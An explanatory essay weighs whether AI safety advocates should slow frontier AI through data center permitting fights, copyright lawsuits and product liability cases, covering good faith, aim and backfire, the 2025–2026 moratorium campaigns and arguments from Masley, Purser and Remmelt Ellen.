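# Slowing AI through environmental, copyright and liability fights: good faith, aim and backfire

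## How a fight over water, copyright or injury can become a way to slow AI

Some AI researchers, company executives and campaigners believe that advanced AI could cause mass death, a permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. These dangers are called catastrophic risk. Safety advocates are people who want AI slowed or regulated mainly because of these dangers, and they are chiefly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their main argument is that companies are making models more capable faster than researchers are learning to predict or control them, so a year's delay might let the work on control catch up.

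Several heads of leading AI companies have said they would like to go slower too. A March 2026 press release from the Office of Senator Sanders collected their remarks. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so a general slowdown probably has to come from outside the companies, by law or treaty.

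The US Congress has passed no law that caps what an AI model may be able to do or requires a company to get a licence before training one. But AI companies have to build facilities, copy material and sell products, and older laws govern all three. Agencies and courts already enforce those laws, so using them takes no new vote in Congress. A safety advocate can see them as a way to slow AI.

An indirect lever is a law, lawsuit or campaign that may slow AI although it targets some other harm. It usually starts with an unrelated grievance, a complaint whose remedy does not depend on how dangerous the model is. For example, if a data center drains an aquifer, the loss of water is the same whether its servers are sorting photographs or training a highly dangerous model.

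### The three levers

The first way to slow AI is through energy and permitting. Creating a model (training) and running it for users (inference) both happen in data centers, large buildings full of servers that need a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. Before construction starts, a developer typically needs suitably zoned land, local building permits and a grid connection. Many projects also need state environmental approvals, such as the wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits listed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The grid connection can be slow to get. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that the state's grid operator had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data center load in its queue in May 2026, more than 8 of which had arrived in 2025. Regulators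 also have to decide who pays for the new lines and power plants. Officials can refuse or delay a project at each of these steps, often after a hearing where residents speak. Grist's Teirstein and Yoder report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that between January and March 2026 at least 75 projects, with a combined value of about $130 billion, hit delays or came to a stop. Fewer or later data centers mean less computing for training and inference, although a developer refused in one county can apply in another.

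Copyright suits target a developer's training data rather than its data centres. Training a language model requires copying an enormous quantity of text. American law gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work, but the fair use defence permits some copying without permission or payment. Courts consider the purpose of the use (in particular whether it makes something new out of the original), the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Developers argue that a model learns patterns from books and does not republish them. Authors answer that the model's output competes with theirs and that developers could have bought licences. A developer who loses may owe damages, which by statute can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and a judge can also order it to stop copying or destroy the infringing copies. The developer may also pay for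 licences and carry on, which would make AI more expensive and perhaps slow it a little. Other countries have different rules. Conference notes on The Laboratorium, a law professor's blog, describe Japan and some Southeast Asian countries as having tried to support AI developers with broad exemptions for text and data mining.

A person injured by a product can sue the company that made it, usually for negligence or product liability. In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused the injury as a result. In a product liability case, the argument is that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate, and for some defects American courts do not require proof of carelessness. Suppose a chatbot encourages a distressed user to harm himself and he does. His family might argue that the company knew its chatbot behaved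 this way in long conversations and released it anyway. The company might reply that software is not legally a "product", or that the user's own decision caused the harm. Verdicts for families like this one slow AI mainly by making companies expect more of them. Lawyers and insurers then ask for more testing before a release, and some releases come later or not at all.

### Four relations between motive and complaint

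A safety advocate who joins a fight over water may relate to the complaint in quite different ways. In a hypothetical case, a company wants to build a data center outside a farming town and cool it with water from the aquifer that feeds the town's wells. Helen, a safety advocate, believes the models trained there could lead to catastrophe.

Suppose Helen testifies about the wells at the permit hearing, though she does not care about them and has never looked at the company's figures. If a brewery had asked for the same water, she would have stayed home. The wells are then a pretext, a reason she gives to hide her real one and that she does not hold or would not act on.

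In another version of this case, Helen owns one of the wells. She fears for her water and also fears an AI catastrophe, and she would have turned out against the brewery too. She has a mixed motive, meaning two sincere reasons at once. She may still talk only about water at the hearing, because the permit board has no power over human extinction. If she does, listeners can't tell her from the Helen who was pretending.

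Or Helen lives three states away and has no well. The farmers have already hired a lawyer and are running out of money, so she pays the bill. This is an alliance with sincere claimants. Her reason differs from theirs, but the farmers who testify believe what they say. She may or may not have told them why she is paying, and the public may or may not know. If she hides her money and presents the campaign as a spontaneous citizens' movement, she is astroturfing, even if the farmers' complaint is real.

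The farmers may also win without Helen's involvement. Their dispute slows AI slightly, and Helen, a safety advocate, is pleased when she reads about the win in the newspaper, but the effect matches her aim only by coincidence.

The hearing transcript and the refused permit could be the same in all of these stories, but people would react differently if the company offered to cool its servers with recycled wastewater and leave the aquifer alone. The farmers would have what they wanted and could stop fighting. The Helen with a pretext would raise a new objection, such as traffic. The Helen with a well would drop the water complaint, and if she kept fighting she would have to give her other reasons. Helen the donor would lose her allies, while Helen the newspaper reader would only be disappointed. Outsiders seldom see such a clear test, so an accusation of pretext usually has to rely on what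 a person has said or done elsewhere.

Real disputes involve more people than Helen's. Teirstein and Yoder found that people join the same local fight for varied reasons, including light pollution, greenhouse gas emissions and existential fears about AI. A group can therefore have several motives even if each person in it has only one.

### From 2023 to the first statewide moratorium

The main events run as follows.

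- In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a safety advocate, sought money through Manifund's *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a funding page, for lawsuits over data, misuse of models and polluting computing.
- On 8 December 2025 more than 230 environmental and other groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on new data centers.
- On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, a bill to halt construction until Congress legislates against the dangers of AI.
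- On 11 June 2026 more than 500 groups sent Congress a second letter asking for a moratorium.
- On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium in the country.

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, organised both letters. According to its press release *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), it had called for a moratorium on its own in October 2025 and was probably the first national organisation to do so. The December letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), gives reasons that a utility regulator would recognise. The signers wrote that if the number of data centers triples in five years, the centers will use as much electricity as about 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million. They added that fossil fuels supply 56 percent of the electricity data centers use, and that electricity rates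 rose 21.3 percent between 2021 and 2024, which they blamed largely on data centers. Only one item on their list, job losses, concerns what AI can do rather than what it consumes. For that item they relied on an AI executive's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear.

The letter does not mention catastrophic risk. Its signers include Greenpeace USA, Physicians for Social Responsibility, 100 Grannies in Iowa and many groups that have fought gas pipelines, fracking and nuclear waste, but no group known for work on AI safety. When Wenonah Hauter, who directs Food & Water Watch, spoke of "an existential threat for communities", she meant environmental damage and utility bills. On this evidence, the signers were sincere about their stated concerns, and any help the letter gave safety advocates looks coincidental.

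More than 520 organisations from 48 states signed the June letter, though the headline of the announcement, Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), has slightly lower figures. The signers narrowed the demand to "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind. They kept the December text's language about energy, water and prices, and its sentence on lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. On the same day, a new national coalition started work, aiming to put the resources and members of national groups behind state and local campaigns.

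New York's moratorium stops only some data center permits. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the terms of Hochul's Executive Order No. 62. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation must stop processing discretionary permits, which it can choose whether to grant, for building or expanding any data center that uses or can use 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts is roughly the average power use of 40,000 American homes. The department can still process applications it had found complete before 14 July, and the order doesn't stop local permits or routine state registrations that involve no discretion. It also exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*, from the association of state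 environmental agencies, confirms the date and the threshold.

The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide study of how data centers affect energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. None of these topics concerns how AI models behave. Lawyers disagree about how long the pause can last. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) found no fixed deadline in the order, only Hochul's estimate of about a year, while another firm, Anderson Kill, told clients that the study has a 12-month limit.

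When Hochul acted, the legislature had already passed a stricter bill, on 4 June. It would impose a one-year moratorium starting at 20 megawatts and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. The difference between that threshold and Hochul's 50 megawatts matters less for the biggest projects than for mid-sized ones. According to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 28 large data centers in the grid queue would add 9,682 megawatts, an average of nearly 350 each. Smaller projects may be able to stay below Hochul's threshold, and Davis Polk advised clients to consider whether they could restructure to do so. On 2 December 2026 the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*.

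Most of the activity has been local. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had recorded 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. The count includes ordinary regulations as well as moratoriums. By then, regardless of what safety advocates had done, there was a large movement with its own reasons for wanting fewer data centers.

People who join or encourage such fights face three charges. The first is bad faith, which means they do not mean what they say about wells or novelists. This is called pretext, or astroturfing if they also hide their funding. The second is poor aim, since a permit freeze in one state or a royalty for authors may leave the most dangerous models untouched or send the work elsewhere. The third is backfire, which means a tactic leaves its user's cause weaker than doing nothing would have. The fear is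 that people who catch a safety advocate exaggerating about water will stop listening when the same person talks about extinction. An advocate can be guilty of one charge and innocent of the others. Helen, for example, is honest about her well, but she may not delay a single training run.

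## Safety advocates who reject the tactic

Some of Helen's critics share her fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, so sympathy for AI companies doesn't explain their objections. They would tell her to stay away from the permit hearing, or at least to be very careful about what she says there.

Andy Masley, a blogger who disputes popular claims about how much water and electricity AI uses, has written the fullest version of the case. He is also an effective altruist, part of a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and he has worried about advanced AI since 2016. Readers often ask why he doesn't leave the mistaken claims alone, since they turn people against data centers and so might slow AI down. He answered in a long essay in 2026.

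### Masley's argument from trust

Masley starts from how strange the warnings sound. Advocates are asking strangers to believe that machines may wipe them out, which is a lot to accept. He thinks every other view about AI's long-run future is somewhat extreme too, so listeners have no moderate position to fall back on. They have also learned, correctly in his opinion, that people use extreme beliefs to excuse breaking ordinary social rules. Someone who believes humanity's survival is at stake, for example, may see little harm in a small lie. Listeners who can't judge the main claim therefore have good reason to check whether the speaker is honest about smaller ones.

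A safety advocate weakens her warning about catastrophe if she knowingly repeats a false figure for a data center's water use, a small claim that anyone can look up. According to Masley, a listener who checks the figure will conclude one of two things. Either the advocate believes in the catastrophe because the belief excuses this kind of behaviour, or she thinks so little of people who disagree with her that she has stopped listening to them, and so would not find out if she were wrong about the catastrophe either.

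Masley also has an objection that applies even if advocates are never caught. He imagines someone in the 1930s who hears about the discovery of the neutron and infers that nuclear weapons could arrive within decades. She can't know how countries will behave once they have them. If she wins people over with rhetorical tricks, others with different theories will feel entitled to use their own, and the public will split into camps that don't talk to each other. By the time the weapons exist, everyone will be too attached to a camp to adjust. Masley calls this "burning the commons". The commons is the ability of people who disagree to argue and learn from one another, and he wants to preserve it because he expects his own account of the danger from AI to be wrong in places.

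Masley thinks restraint also benefits safety advocates themselves, because it sets them apart from a general anger at AI that he regards as often confused. That is a reason for restraint even if other people are already damaging this commons and a few scrupulous advocates can't protect it. He recalls a panelist asking whether effective altruists were just hopping on the AI bandwagon now that more people were worried. Masley had been scorned for years for worrying early, and he found the question the most painful sentence he heard all year. If safety advocates repeat whatever is going around about data centers, more people will mistake them for latecomers.

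Bad claims also affect who joins. AI safety work consists largely of judgment under great uncertainty, and Masley expects people who joined because of a false statistic, and who won't hear it questioned, to be bad at it. This matters more for a research community than for a mass movement, where a careless person's vote counts as much as a careful one's.

Masley also argues that a campaign that turns people against data centers can convince them that AI is a useless fad that could never threaten anyone. He estimates that a chatbot prompt uses about as much energy as ten Google searches. Someone who considers that an outrageous waste will find it hard to believe that the prompt is doing something powerful and new. He kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they had heard it was terrible for the environment. They had not seen how fast the models improve, which he considers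 the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously. Restrictions on data centers might make this worse. Masley thinks they mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, while companies keep training better models that fewer people have tried.

In the last step of his argument, Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants heavy regulation of the AI industry to prevent a catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centers. He suspects voters would call the second candidate tougher on AI. Even if nobody says anything false, a politician who backs a moratorium can then take credit for acting, and anyone who later proposes rules for frontier models is asking for a second AI law that may look unnecessary. Masley thinks a state moratorium would delay AI by hours, so the public would have given its attention to a measure with almost no effect.

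These points don't all support the same conclusion. The ones about trust, the commons and careless recruits are reasons not to use false claims. The one about politicians is a reason to doubt the whole campaign against data centers, even if it is honest. The one about useless AI falls somewhere between, since it depends on people overestimating a prompt's environmental impact, whether or not they got that idea from a safety advocate.

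### What Masley concedes

Masley describes these opinions as "not-super-confident" and puts the effect of the backlash on AI safety somewhere between neutral and somewhat negative. He once decided to pause his writing about data centers because he couldn't tell whether it was doing good or serious harm. He is least sure about the two candidates, and concedes that voters might get both a moratorium and serious regulation of models. He also distrusts his own judgment, since he enjoys correcting the backlash and it would suit him if it were also bad for safety. He wrote in an earlier post, *A history of the data center panic*, that he doesn't know what to do about AI risk and so doesn't jump in to criticise other people's plans.

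Two of his concessions limit the argument more than this general modesty does. He knows of no AI safety group that uses the false statistics, and nobody senior in the field has ever asked him to keep quiet about them. Most of the safety groups he knows will patiently explain, if asked, that the water story is slightly inaccurate. If he is right, then on honesty he is warning about a temptation rather than accusing anyone.

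He also says he would be proved wrong if the backlash grew into a national moratorium, with strict export controls to stop China catching up. He thinks that could be good governance of AI. Export controls are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad, in this case mainly advanced chips.

The text of Sanders's U.S. Senate bill has both parts. It would impose a national halt, which also covers upgrades to existing data centers, and ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. It also partly addresses the worry about politicians who look tough without regulating models, because the halt would end only after Congress had required the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release, on grounds that include "the future of humanity".

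The bill only partly matches what Masley wants. He has China in mind, but the bill would cut off any ally that lacked similar laws, and those laws cover union jobs and household electricity bills as well as dangerous models. The bill is also unlikely to pass. One superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave it a "less than zero" chance, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* (2026). The campaigns that do win are local and state ones, which Masley thinks are nearly useless.

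### Guilt by association

Sanders announced his bill in March 2026, shortly before introducing it. A safety advocate on LessWrong, an online forum with many members who fear an AI catastrophe, raised a different objection. The writer took Sanders's fears about loss of control seriously and credited him with stating them in the announcement, but criticized him for choosing to ban data centers when he could have proposed, for example, a tax on computing power. Much of the public opposition to data centers comes from complaints about water and energy, which the writer considered weak. The writer therefore expected people to see a ban as an environmental measure, whatever Sanders intended.

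The writer also predicted that opponents of regulation would point to the bill as proof that AI safety is left-wing populism and environmentalism in disguise. People would then be suspicious of later proposals to control the computing used for frontier models before they had read them. The precedent the writer had in mind was the technology industry's backlash against progressives in 2024, which was still shaping federal AI policy two years later. The writer thought it better to build a nonpartisan coalition, persuade legislators that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and work towards a treaty against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with international monitoring of data centers.

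Sanders's public case supports either reading. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement on 23 February, he put land, water and electricity costs first and then said that environmental concerns were not the only ones. His bill a month later opens with findings, a section few voters read in any bill. These begin with warnings from AI executives and scientists, including the researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

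Nat Purser, a policy advocate who shares many of Sanders's worries about AI, also noticed the order of topics in the February statement. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* (2026), she accepts that his fear of catastrophe is sincere but calls the bill a "progressive policy grab bag". She argues that the moratorium makes Congress less likely to deal with safety review, job losses, utility bills, subsidies or union labour by tying them all together. She would rather Congress gave an AI safety institute the power to require evaluations of frontier models, passed chip export controls separately, and protected employees who report dangers. She writes that Congress should not conflate AI governance with the protection of communities "for expediency's sake".

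The LessWrong writer did see ways the bill could turn out well. In the best scenario, the bill fails, but senators get used to discussing a pause, policymakers in Washington recognize the danger, and the technology industry has less to resent because no moratorium takes effect. In another, the bill passes and stays in force for six to twelve months, just long enough to leave the most important decisions to whoever wins the presidency in 2028.

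Both the hopeful scenario and the gloomy one begin with a well-known left-wing senator proposing a ban that goes nowhere. Opponents can quote the bill for years even if it never passes. The outcome depends on how other people react, especially Republicans, and Purser declines to guess. She thinks the bill could establish AI safety in people's minds as a left-wing issue, or could push Republicans to think harder about AI. The bill may also just reflect public opinion without changing it much. A public that is ready to ban data centers is probably ready for other limits on AI as well, whether or not Sanders proposes anything.

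Association with safety advocates can put off people on the left, too. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some on the left regard such talk as the AI industry's own hype, and they may feel about safety advocates much as the LessWrong writer feels about environmentalists.

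### Lying, hiding and joining

People who dislike the tactic give Helen three separate pieces of advice, though they tend to call the whole tactic dishonest. They tell her not to say false things, not to hide her reason, and not to join the coalition at all. The three are easier to tell apart if every environmental claim at her hearing is true: the aquifer is falling, the data center would drain it faster, and Helen quotes the figures correctly.

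If Helen says only true things, the advice against saying false things no longer applies to her, and neither does most of Masley's argument. A listener who checks her figures will trust her more, and accurate figures have no special appeal for careless people. But true statements can still mislead. If Helen gives the data center's daily water use and leaves out that the farms around it use fifty times as much, her neighbours will get the wrong idea even though each of her sentences is accurate. Masley objects to misleading claims as well as to lies, so Helen would have to add a sentence about the farms, and she might get less applause.

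His worry about useless AI is also weaker, because a falling water table isn't evidence that the models perform poorly. Some of the worry remains, because a person might still refuse to use a chatbot because of the water and so never see what the models can do.

The advice against hiding one's reason still applies, but only to some versions of Helen. If she would have ignored a brewery, she can quote accurate figures and still deceive her neighbours about why she came. If they find out, they will probably wonder what else she has kept back, and being right about the water may not help her much. Masley comes close to this point when he writes that treating people with respect often means telling them clearly what one believes. Helen would fully answer the objection by telling her neighbours that she worries about the AI models as well as the wells. Sanders has also fully answered it, by including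 human extinction in the text of his bill.

True figures and candour won't satisfy someone who thinks Helen shouldn't join the coalition, because that person objects to what the coalition will do and how others will see it. The LessWrong writer's fear of a partisan label is one such objection, although it would be somewhat weaker if the environmental case were strong, because opponents would have less to mock. Masley's fear that a moratorium will use up the public's interest in AI policy is another.

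A third version of the objection is that Helen's allies will only move the danger somewhere else. The writer of another LessWrong post from 2026, *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, fears extinction and wants more data centers in America. The writer calls safety advocates who support the movement against them "wrong even on their own terms", because stopping construction in the United States shifts it abroad without reducing it. In the worst case, a large share of the world's AI chips would end up in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The post dismisses the panic over water but accepts that electricity prices need a real fix, so its objection doesn't require the locals to be wrong. Effective export controls would weaken the objection, because it assumes that companies can build elsewhere.

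Whether safety advocates should join the opposition to data centers also depends on why people oppose them, and the critics disagree about that. Masley believes opponents mostly mean what they say about water and bills. He cites a poll by the news site Heatmap in which opponents could write out their own reasons, and very few wrote anything that resembled AI safety. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that people don't really know why they are opposed. Three quarters of Americans oppose a data center in their area, support is lower than for a coal plant, and arguments about costs and benefits change support by only a few percent. On this view, people latch onto the stated reasons because they already distrust AI, big technology companies and new construction.

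The difference matters to Helen because neighbours who care only about the aquifer will leave once it is safe, while those who distrust AI might stay and listen to her. But neither writer finds much fear of extinction in the movement so far.

In *Thoughts on the Pause AI Protest* (2026), Phil Hazelden, a programmer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, describes joining a march through London on 28 February. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organised it with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug and several others. Its official purpose was to get the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a global pause in principle. He estimates that about 300 people came. He liked the chant about not wanting to die, but most of the speeches were about other things, such as monopoly power and why it is wrong to run data centers on nuclear energy, which he favours.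 It felt to him like a generic protest against big technology companies, "not something I want to lend weight to".

Hazelden complained that his presence counted towards a message he didn't hold. Nobody had hidden anything from him, and PauseAI's beliefs were on its placards. He was open to changing his mind, because he thinks groups that disagree deeply should be able to work together on what they share, and he expected to feel better about the day if journalists reported it as a march about extinction. He would consider going to another PauseAI protest, though probably not one it ran jointly with a group he disliked. A full-time PauseAI volunteer who replied to Hazelden wanted more shared protests, arguing that more people had come, the message had suffered little, and most of the public had never thought about superintelligence.

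Safety advocates can also protest without allies from other causes. Michaël Trazzi, who organised a protest in San Francisco on 21 March, told Understanding AI that he wanted a specific request for a pause that people inside the AI companies could support, rather than the largest possible anti-AI protest. About 200 people came, which made it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Refusing allies may limit turnout, though. Six months earlier, hundreds of residents had turned out against one data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has a population of about 8,000.

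Masley sees the backlash as a chance for safety advocates to build ties with ordinary people, and says he isn't asking anyone to shun those who believed the bad statistics. He would want Helen to go to the hearing, use accurate figures and tell her neighbours what else she is afraid of, but he doubts that stopping the data center will make her any safer.

In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Jeff Hauser (2026) criticizes people who hold back. He notes that cancer patients put up with chemotherapy, that Russia burned its own food supplies in 1812 to starve Napoleon's army, and that people will knock down part of a building to contain a fire. He thinks safety advocates who really believed in the catastrophe would sacrifice some of the policies they prefer. This argument has some force against Hazelden, since an embarrassing chant matters little compared with the survival of the species. It is less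 persuasive against Masley or Purser. Patients accept chemotherapy's side effects because the drug reaches the tumour, but Masley and Purser doubt that blocking data centers does much to the AI they fear.

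## Safety advocates who would back other people's fights

Remmelt Ellen, the safety advocate who sought money for lawsuits in 2023, thought that suits over ordinary harms could restrain the AI that Masley and Purser fear. He believes nobody can control highly advanced AI well enough to make it safe. By 2025 he was coordinating research on stopping or pausing AI at the research programme AI Safety Camp, and posting as Remmelt. Some people had told him that outsiders wouldn't restrict AI effectively because they didn't share the goal of preventing extinction. Ellen answered that artists, data workers and climate researchers were already organising against AI for their own reasons and were short of money.

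### Why Ellen preferred lawsuits

Ellen proposed to start by helping artists and writers sue over what he calls data laundering, roughly the training of commercial models on work that companies took from the web without consent, credit or pay. Creators had already filed six class actions in the United States, but Ellen believed nobody had yet sued in the European Union, where he thought the law was stronger. A 2019 EU directive permits some text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material, but it keeps an older condition that the copying must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work. Ellen read this condition as making commercial scraping for AI illegal. If the first suits went well, he hoped to bring similar ones under employment law for underpaid data workers, product safety law for misuse and environmental law for polluting data centers.

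Part of the appeal was that the laws already existed. Safety advocates who want a new law may wait a year or two and get nothing. Ellen also distrusted the rules they were asking for because he expected the companies to help write them. OpenAI had lobbied against the EU classing its GPT models as high-risk, and Anthropic's safety policy let the company continue scaling as long as its staff and board judged the risk of large-scale devastation to be low. A company facing a lawsuit has no draft rules to weaken, and Ellen thought the most it could do was try not to lose. But it can also settle, which ends the case without a ruling on what it may train on.

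In a copyright case, the author has to show that the company copied her book, and the court then considers questions such as the effect on her sales. The judge doesn't have to decide whether superintelligence is possible. Ellen hoped such narrow questions would keep the lawsuits out of the ideological disputes that hold up legislation. Ellen pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find while Congress argued about the climate.

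He also had a diplomatic reason. Researchers in AI ethics, who focus mainly on harms AI already causes, were feuding with safety advocates. Some of the ethics researchers resented how much money went to AI safety while, as they saw it, safety advocates ignored those harms. Ellen didn't expect the two groups ever to like each other, but he thought grants with no conditions attached might at least stop them from hampering each other's work.

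Under this plan, the safety funders would be paying for a slowdown, which Ellen told them was reason enough to give, while the artists would be suing over their own work. The funders would be in the position of Helen, the donor who pays the farmers' lawyer. Ellen thinks the exploitation of artists and workers is part of the path to extinction, so for him the two causes are nearly the same. He stated the funders' reason publicly, where any artist could read it, but left out the project's details because he was still pitching it to a funder.

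### The coal plant

One reader of the plan defended it by comparing it to the case of an environmental group that wants to stop a new coal plant because of its carbon emissions. The site lacks proper planning permission, and the locals are furious that the plant will ruin their view, so they are protesting and suing. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the locals but not the environmental group.

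The commenter thought the group would still be insane not to help. The dispute uses up the developer's money and time and damages its reputation, new sites are hard to find, and the whole project may collapse. People who would never have campaigned about carbon do most of the campaigning, and some may take up the group's cause afterwards. A nice view is also worth protecting. Forcing AI companies to respect copyright could similarly slow all of them at once, and the commenter expected it to be easier than a pause because more people would support it.

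Data center disputes since then support much of this. According to Understanding AI, Heatmap found that more than 25 projects were cancelled in 2025 following local opposition, and that 40 percent of the projects that met opposition were cancelled. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay addressed to effective altruists, puts the number of potential allies at more than 800 community groups in 49 states and concludes that "you don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones". Occasionally such allies support a safety measure directly. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and in 2024 it endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed.

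The comparison is weaker on what a single victory achieves. Climate damage depends roughly on the total carbon emitted, so if a coal plant never opens and nothing equally dirty replaces it, the environmental group has achieved a small part of its goal. The danger from a frontier model depends on what the model can do. Suppose a company plans to train one in four months using five equal data centers, and residents block one of the five. The company can still train the same model in five months using the other four. Safety advocates have gained a month, which they may value, but they still face the same model. If the company instead has to pay one author, they may not gain even a month, since it can pay without changing the model.

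Residents can also win on terms that do little for a safety advocate. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) recounts how campaigners in Uruguay went to court in 2022 to find out what Google was planning there. The company meant to cool its servers with 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, in a place where water was already very short. Google went ahead after agreeing to build a smaller facility and cool it without water. This saved the campaigners' drinking water, but a safety advocate would have gained only the reduction in size. In North Carolina, a developer withdrew a project in Matthews and then proposed a similar one a hundred miles to the north. The commenter had allowed for moves like this, so the argument depends on good sites being scarce.

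The comparison works better for a court ruling that binds every developer in a country than for one permit or one royalty. A ban on training without consent could force companies to discard data or negotiate with millions of people. Ellen said such a ban was closer to what artists wanted. The artists he spoke to wanted companies to ask them first, and would have preferred that no large models regurgitated their work. Another safety advocate in the discussion worried that fair royalties would satisfy most artists without reducing the risk of extinction.

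The coal comparison also leaves out disclosure. Everyone at the planning meeting knows that an environmental group opposes coal, but an illustrator may not know why people worried about extinction are paying her legal bills, and she may mind when she finds out. The comparison is a fair argument for helping her, but it doesn't show that it's acceptable for the donors to keep quiet about their reason.

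### Sympathetic insiders and bad precedents

Another safety advocate thought nuisance lawsuits would alienate AI company employees who share the fear of catastrophe and can argue for caution from within. The suits would persuade these employees that safety advocates weren't acting in good faith. The critic didn't object to protests or to asking governments for a moratorium, and would have accepted alienating the employees if the suits were likely to save everyone, but expected the suits to be only a minor nuisance.

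Ellen replied that friendly relations with the companies had not restrained them. Safety advocates had helped some of them get started, and the companies had kept scaling. He contrasted this with animal welfare groups, which talk to companies but also publicise their failings, draft binding commitments for them to sign and increase public pressure as the talks go on. In his view, people who are afraid of losing a company leader's favour have nothing to bargain with. The critic conceded that the old approach had relied too heavily on working from the inside and agreed that safety advocates also needed outside pressure. Neither of them returned to the question of nuisance suits.

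A later protest suggests that confrontation doesn't necessarily drive sympathetic insiders away. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks. They wanted Google to commit to stop releasing models if every other company did the same. They gave up for health reasons before Google agreed to anything, but Trazzi told Understanding AI that support from Google employees had been crucial. But Trazzi and Sheremet were asking for exactly what they wanted. An employee who respected them for that might still resent a copyright suit paid for by someone with no interest in copyright.

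The word "nuisance" also implies that the claims are weak. It doesn't fit the claim of an illustrator whose drawings a company copied, whoever pays her lawyer.

Another commenter warned that a lost case can do lasting damage by setting a precedent. The commenter's example was Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. The commenter thought she had brought frivolous cases against technology companies, and that her defeats had made it harder for the agency to bring good ones. Ellen agreed, pointing out that the lawyers in an early American suit over Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had made technical mistakes, such as calling its outputs "mosaics". He wanted to prepare the European case more carefully. He noted that EU courts don't set binding precedents in the way American ones do, but that judges still look at what other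 judges have decided.

A German case has given the warning more weight. A plaintiff sued LAION, an organisation that compiles training datasets for image generators, and lost twice. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI and Copyright Case Tracker*, the appeal court held that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining cover AI training. It also held that owners who opt out online must do so in a form that machines can read and act on, and must prove that the opt-out was valid. This is close to the opposite of Ellen's reading of the directive. The plaintiff has appealed to Germany's Federal Supreme Court, so the ruling may not stand. LAION could also rely on a separate exception for scientific research, which a commercial developer might not be able to use.

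Getty Images, a photo agency, did little better in Britain against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty first sought compensation for 12 million photographs, then cut the claim to 11,383 images. Revera's *Litigation against Generative AI Companies* reports that in November 2025 the judge dismissed Getty's main copyright claims and found only minimal trademark infringement in early versions of the generator. The two defeats leave the next claimant in either country in a worse position, though they don't show that a better prepared case would have failed.

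A safety advocate who favoured a global pause thought lawsuits might be too slow, because companies could drag out appeals until it was too late to matter, but offered to contribute if any case was likely to finish within six to twelve months. Ellen replied that a treaty would take longer. Countries took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on one against the spread of nuclear weapons, even though people could watch films of the bombs going off. The German case supports the advocate's concern, since the first ruling came in September 2024 and the appeals have not finished, but no government has signed a treaty to pause AI either.

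In March 2025 Remmelt posted a map of 40 American copyright suits against AI companies, up from the six he had counted in 2023. The increase is good news for his strategy but probably weakens his case for funding it in the United States, since creators there were evidently finding lawyers.

### Wider alliances

Ellen has since extended the idea beyond copyright. In *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* he suggests paying for lawsuits by artists and privacy advocates, helping unions publicise their negotiations over AI, and campaigning for auditors who could block unsafe products. He thinks communities with very different outlooks can each restrict something AI companies need, such as data or hardware, without agreeing on why.

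In his series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025), Ellen expected investors to lose faith in AI companies and urged donors to fund a resistance movement that could act while the companies were weak. His list of groups worth funding included voice actors, technology workers and Christian organisations, alongside PauseAI and Stop AI, which both fear human extinction from AI. He admitted that some of these groups would find others objectionable. No such crash had happened by early December 2026.

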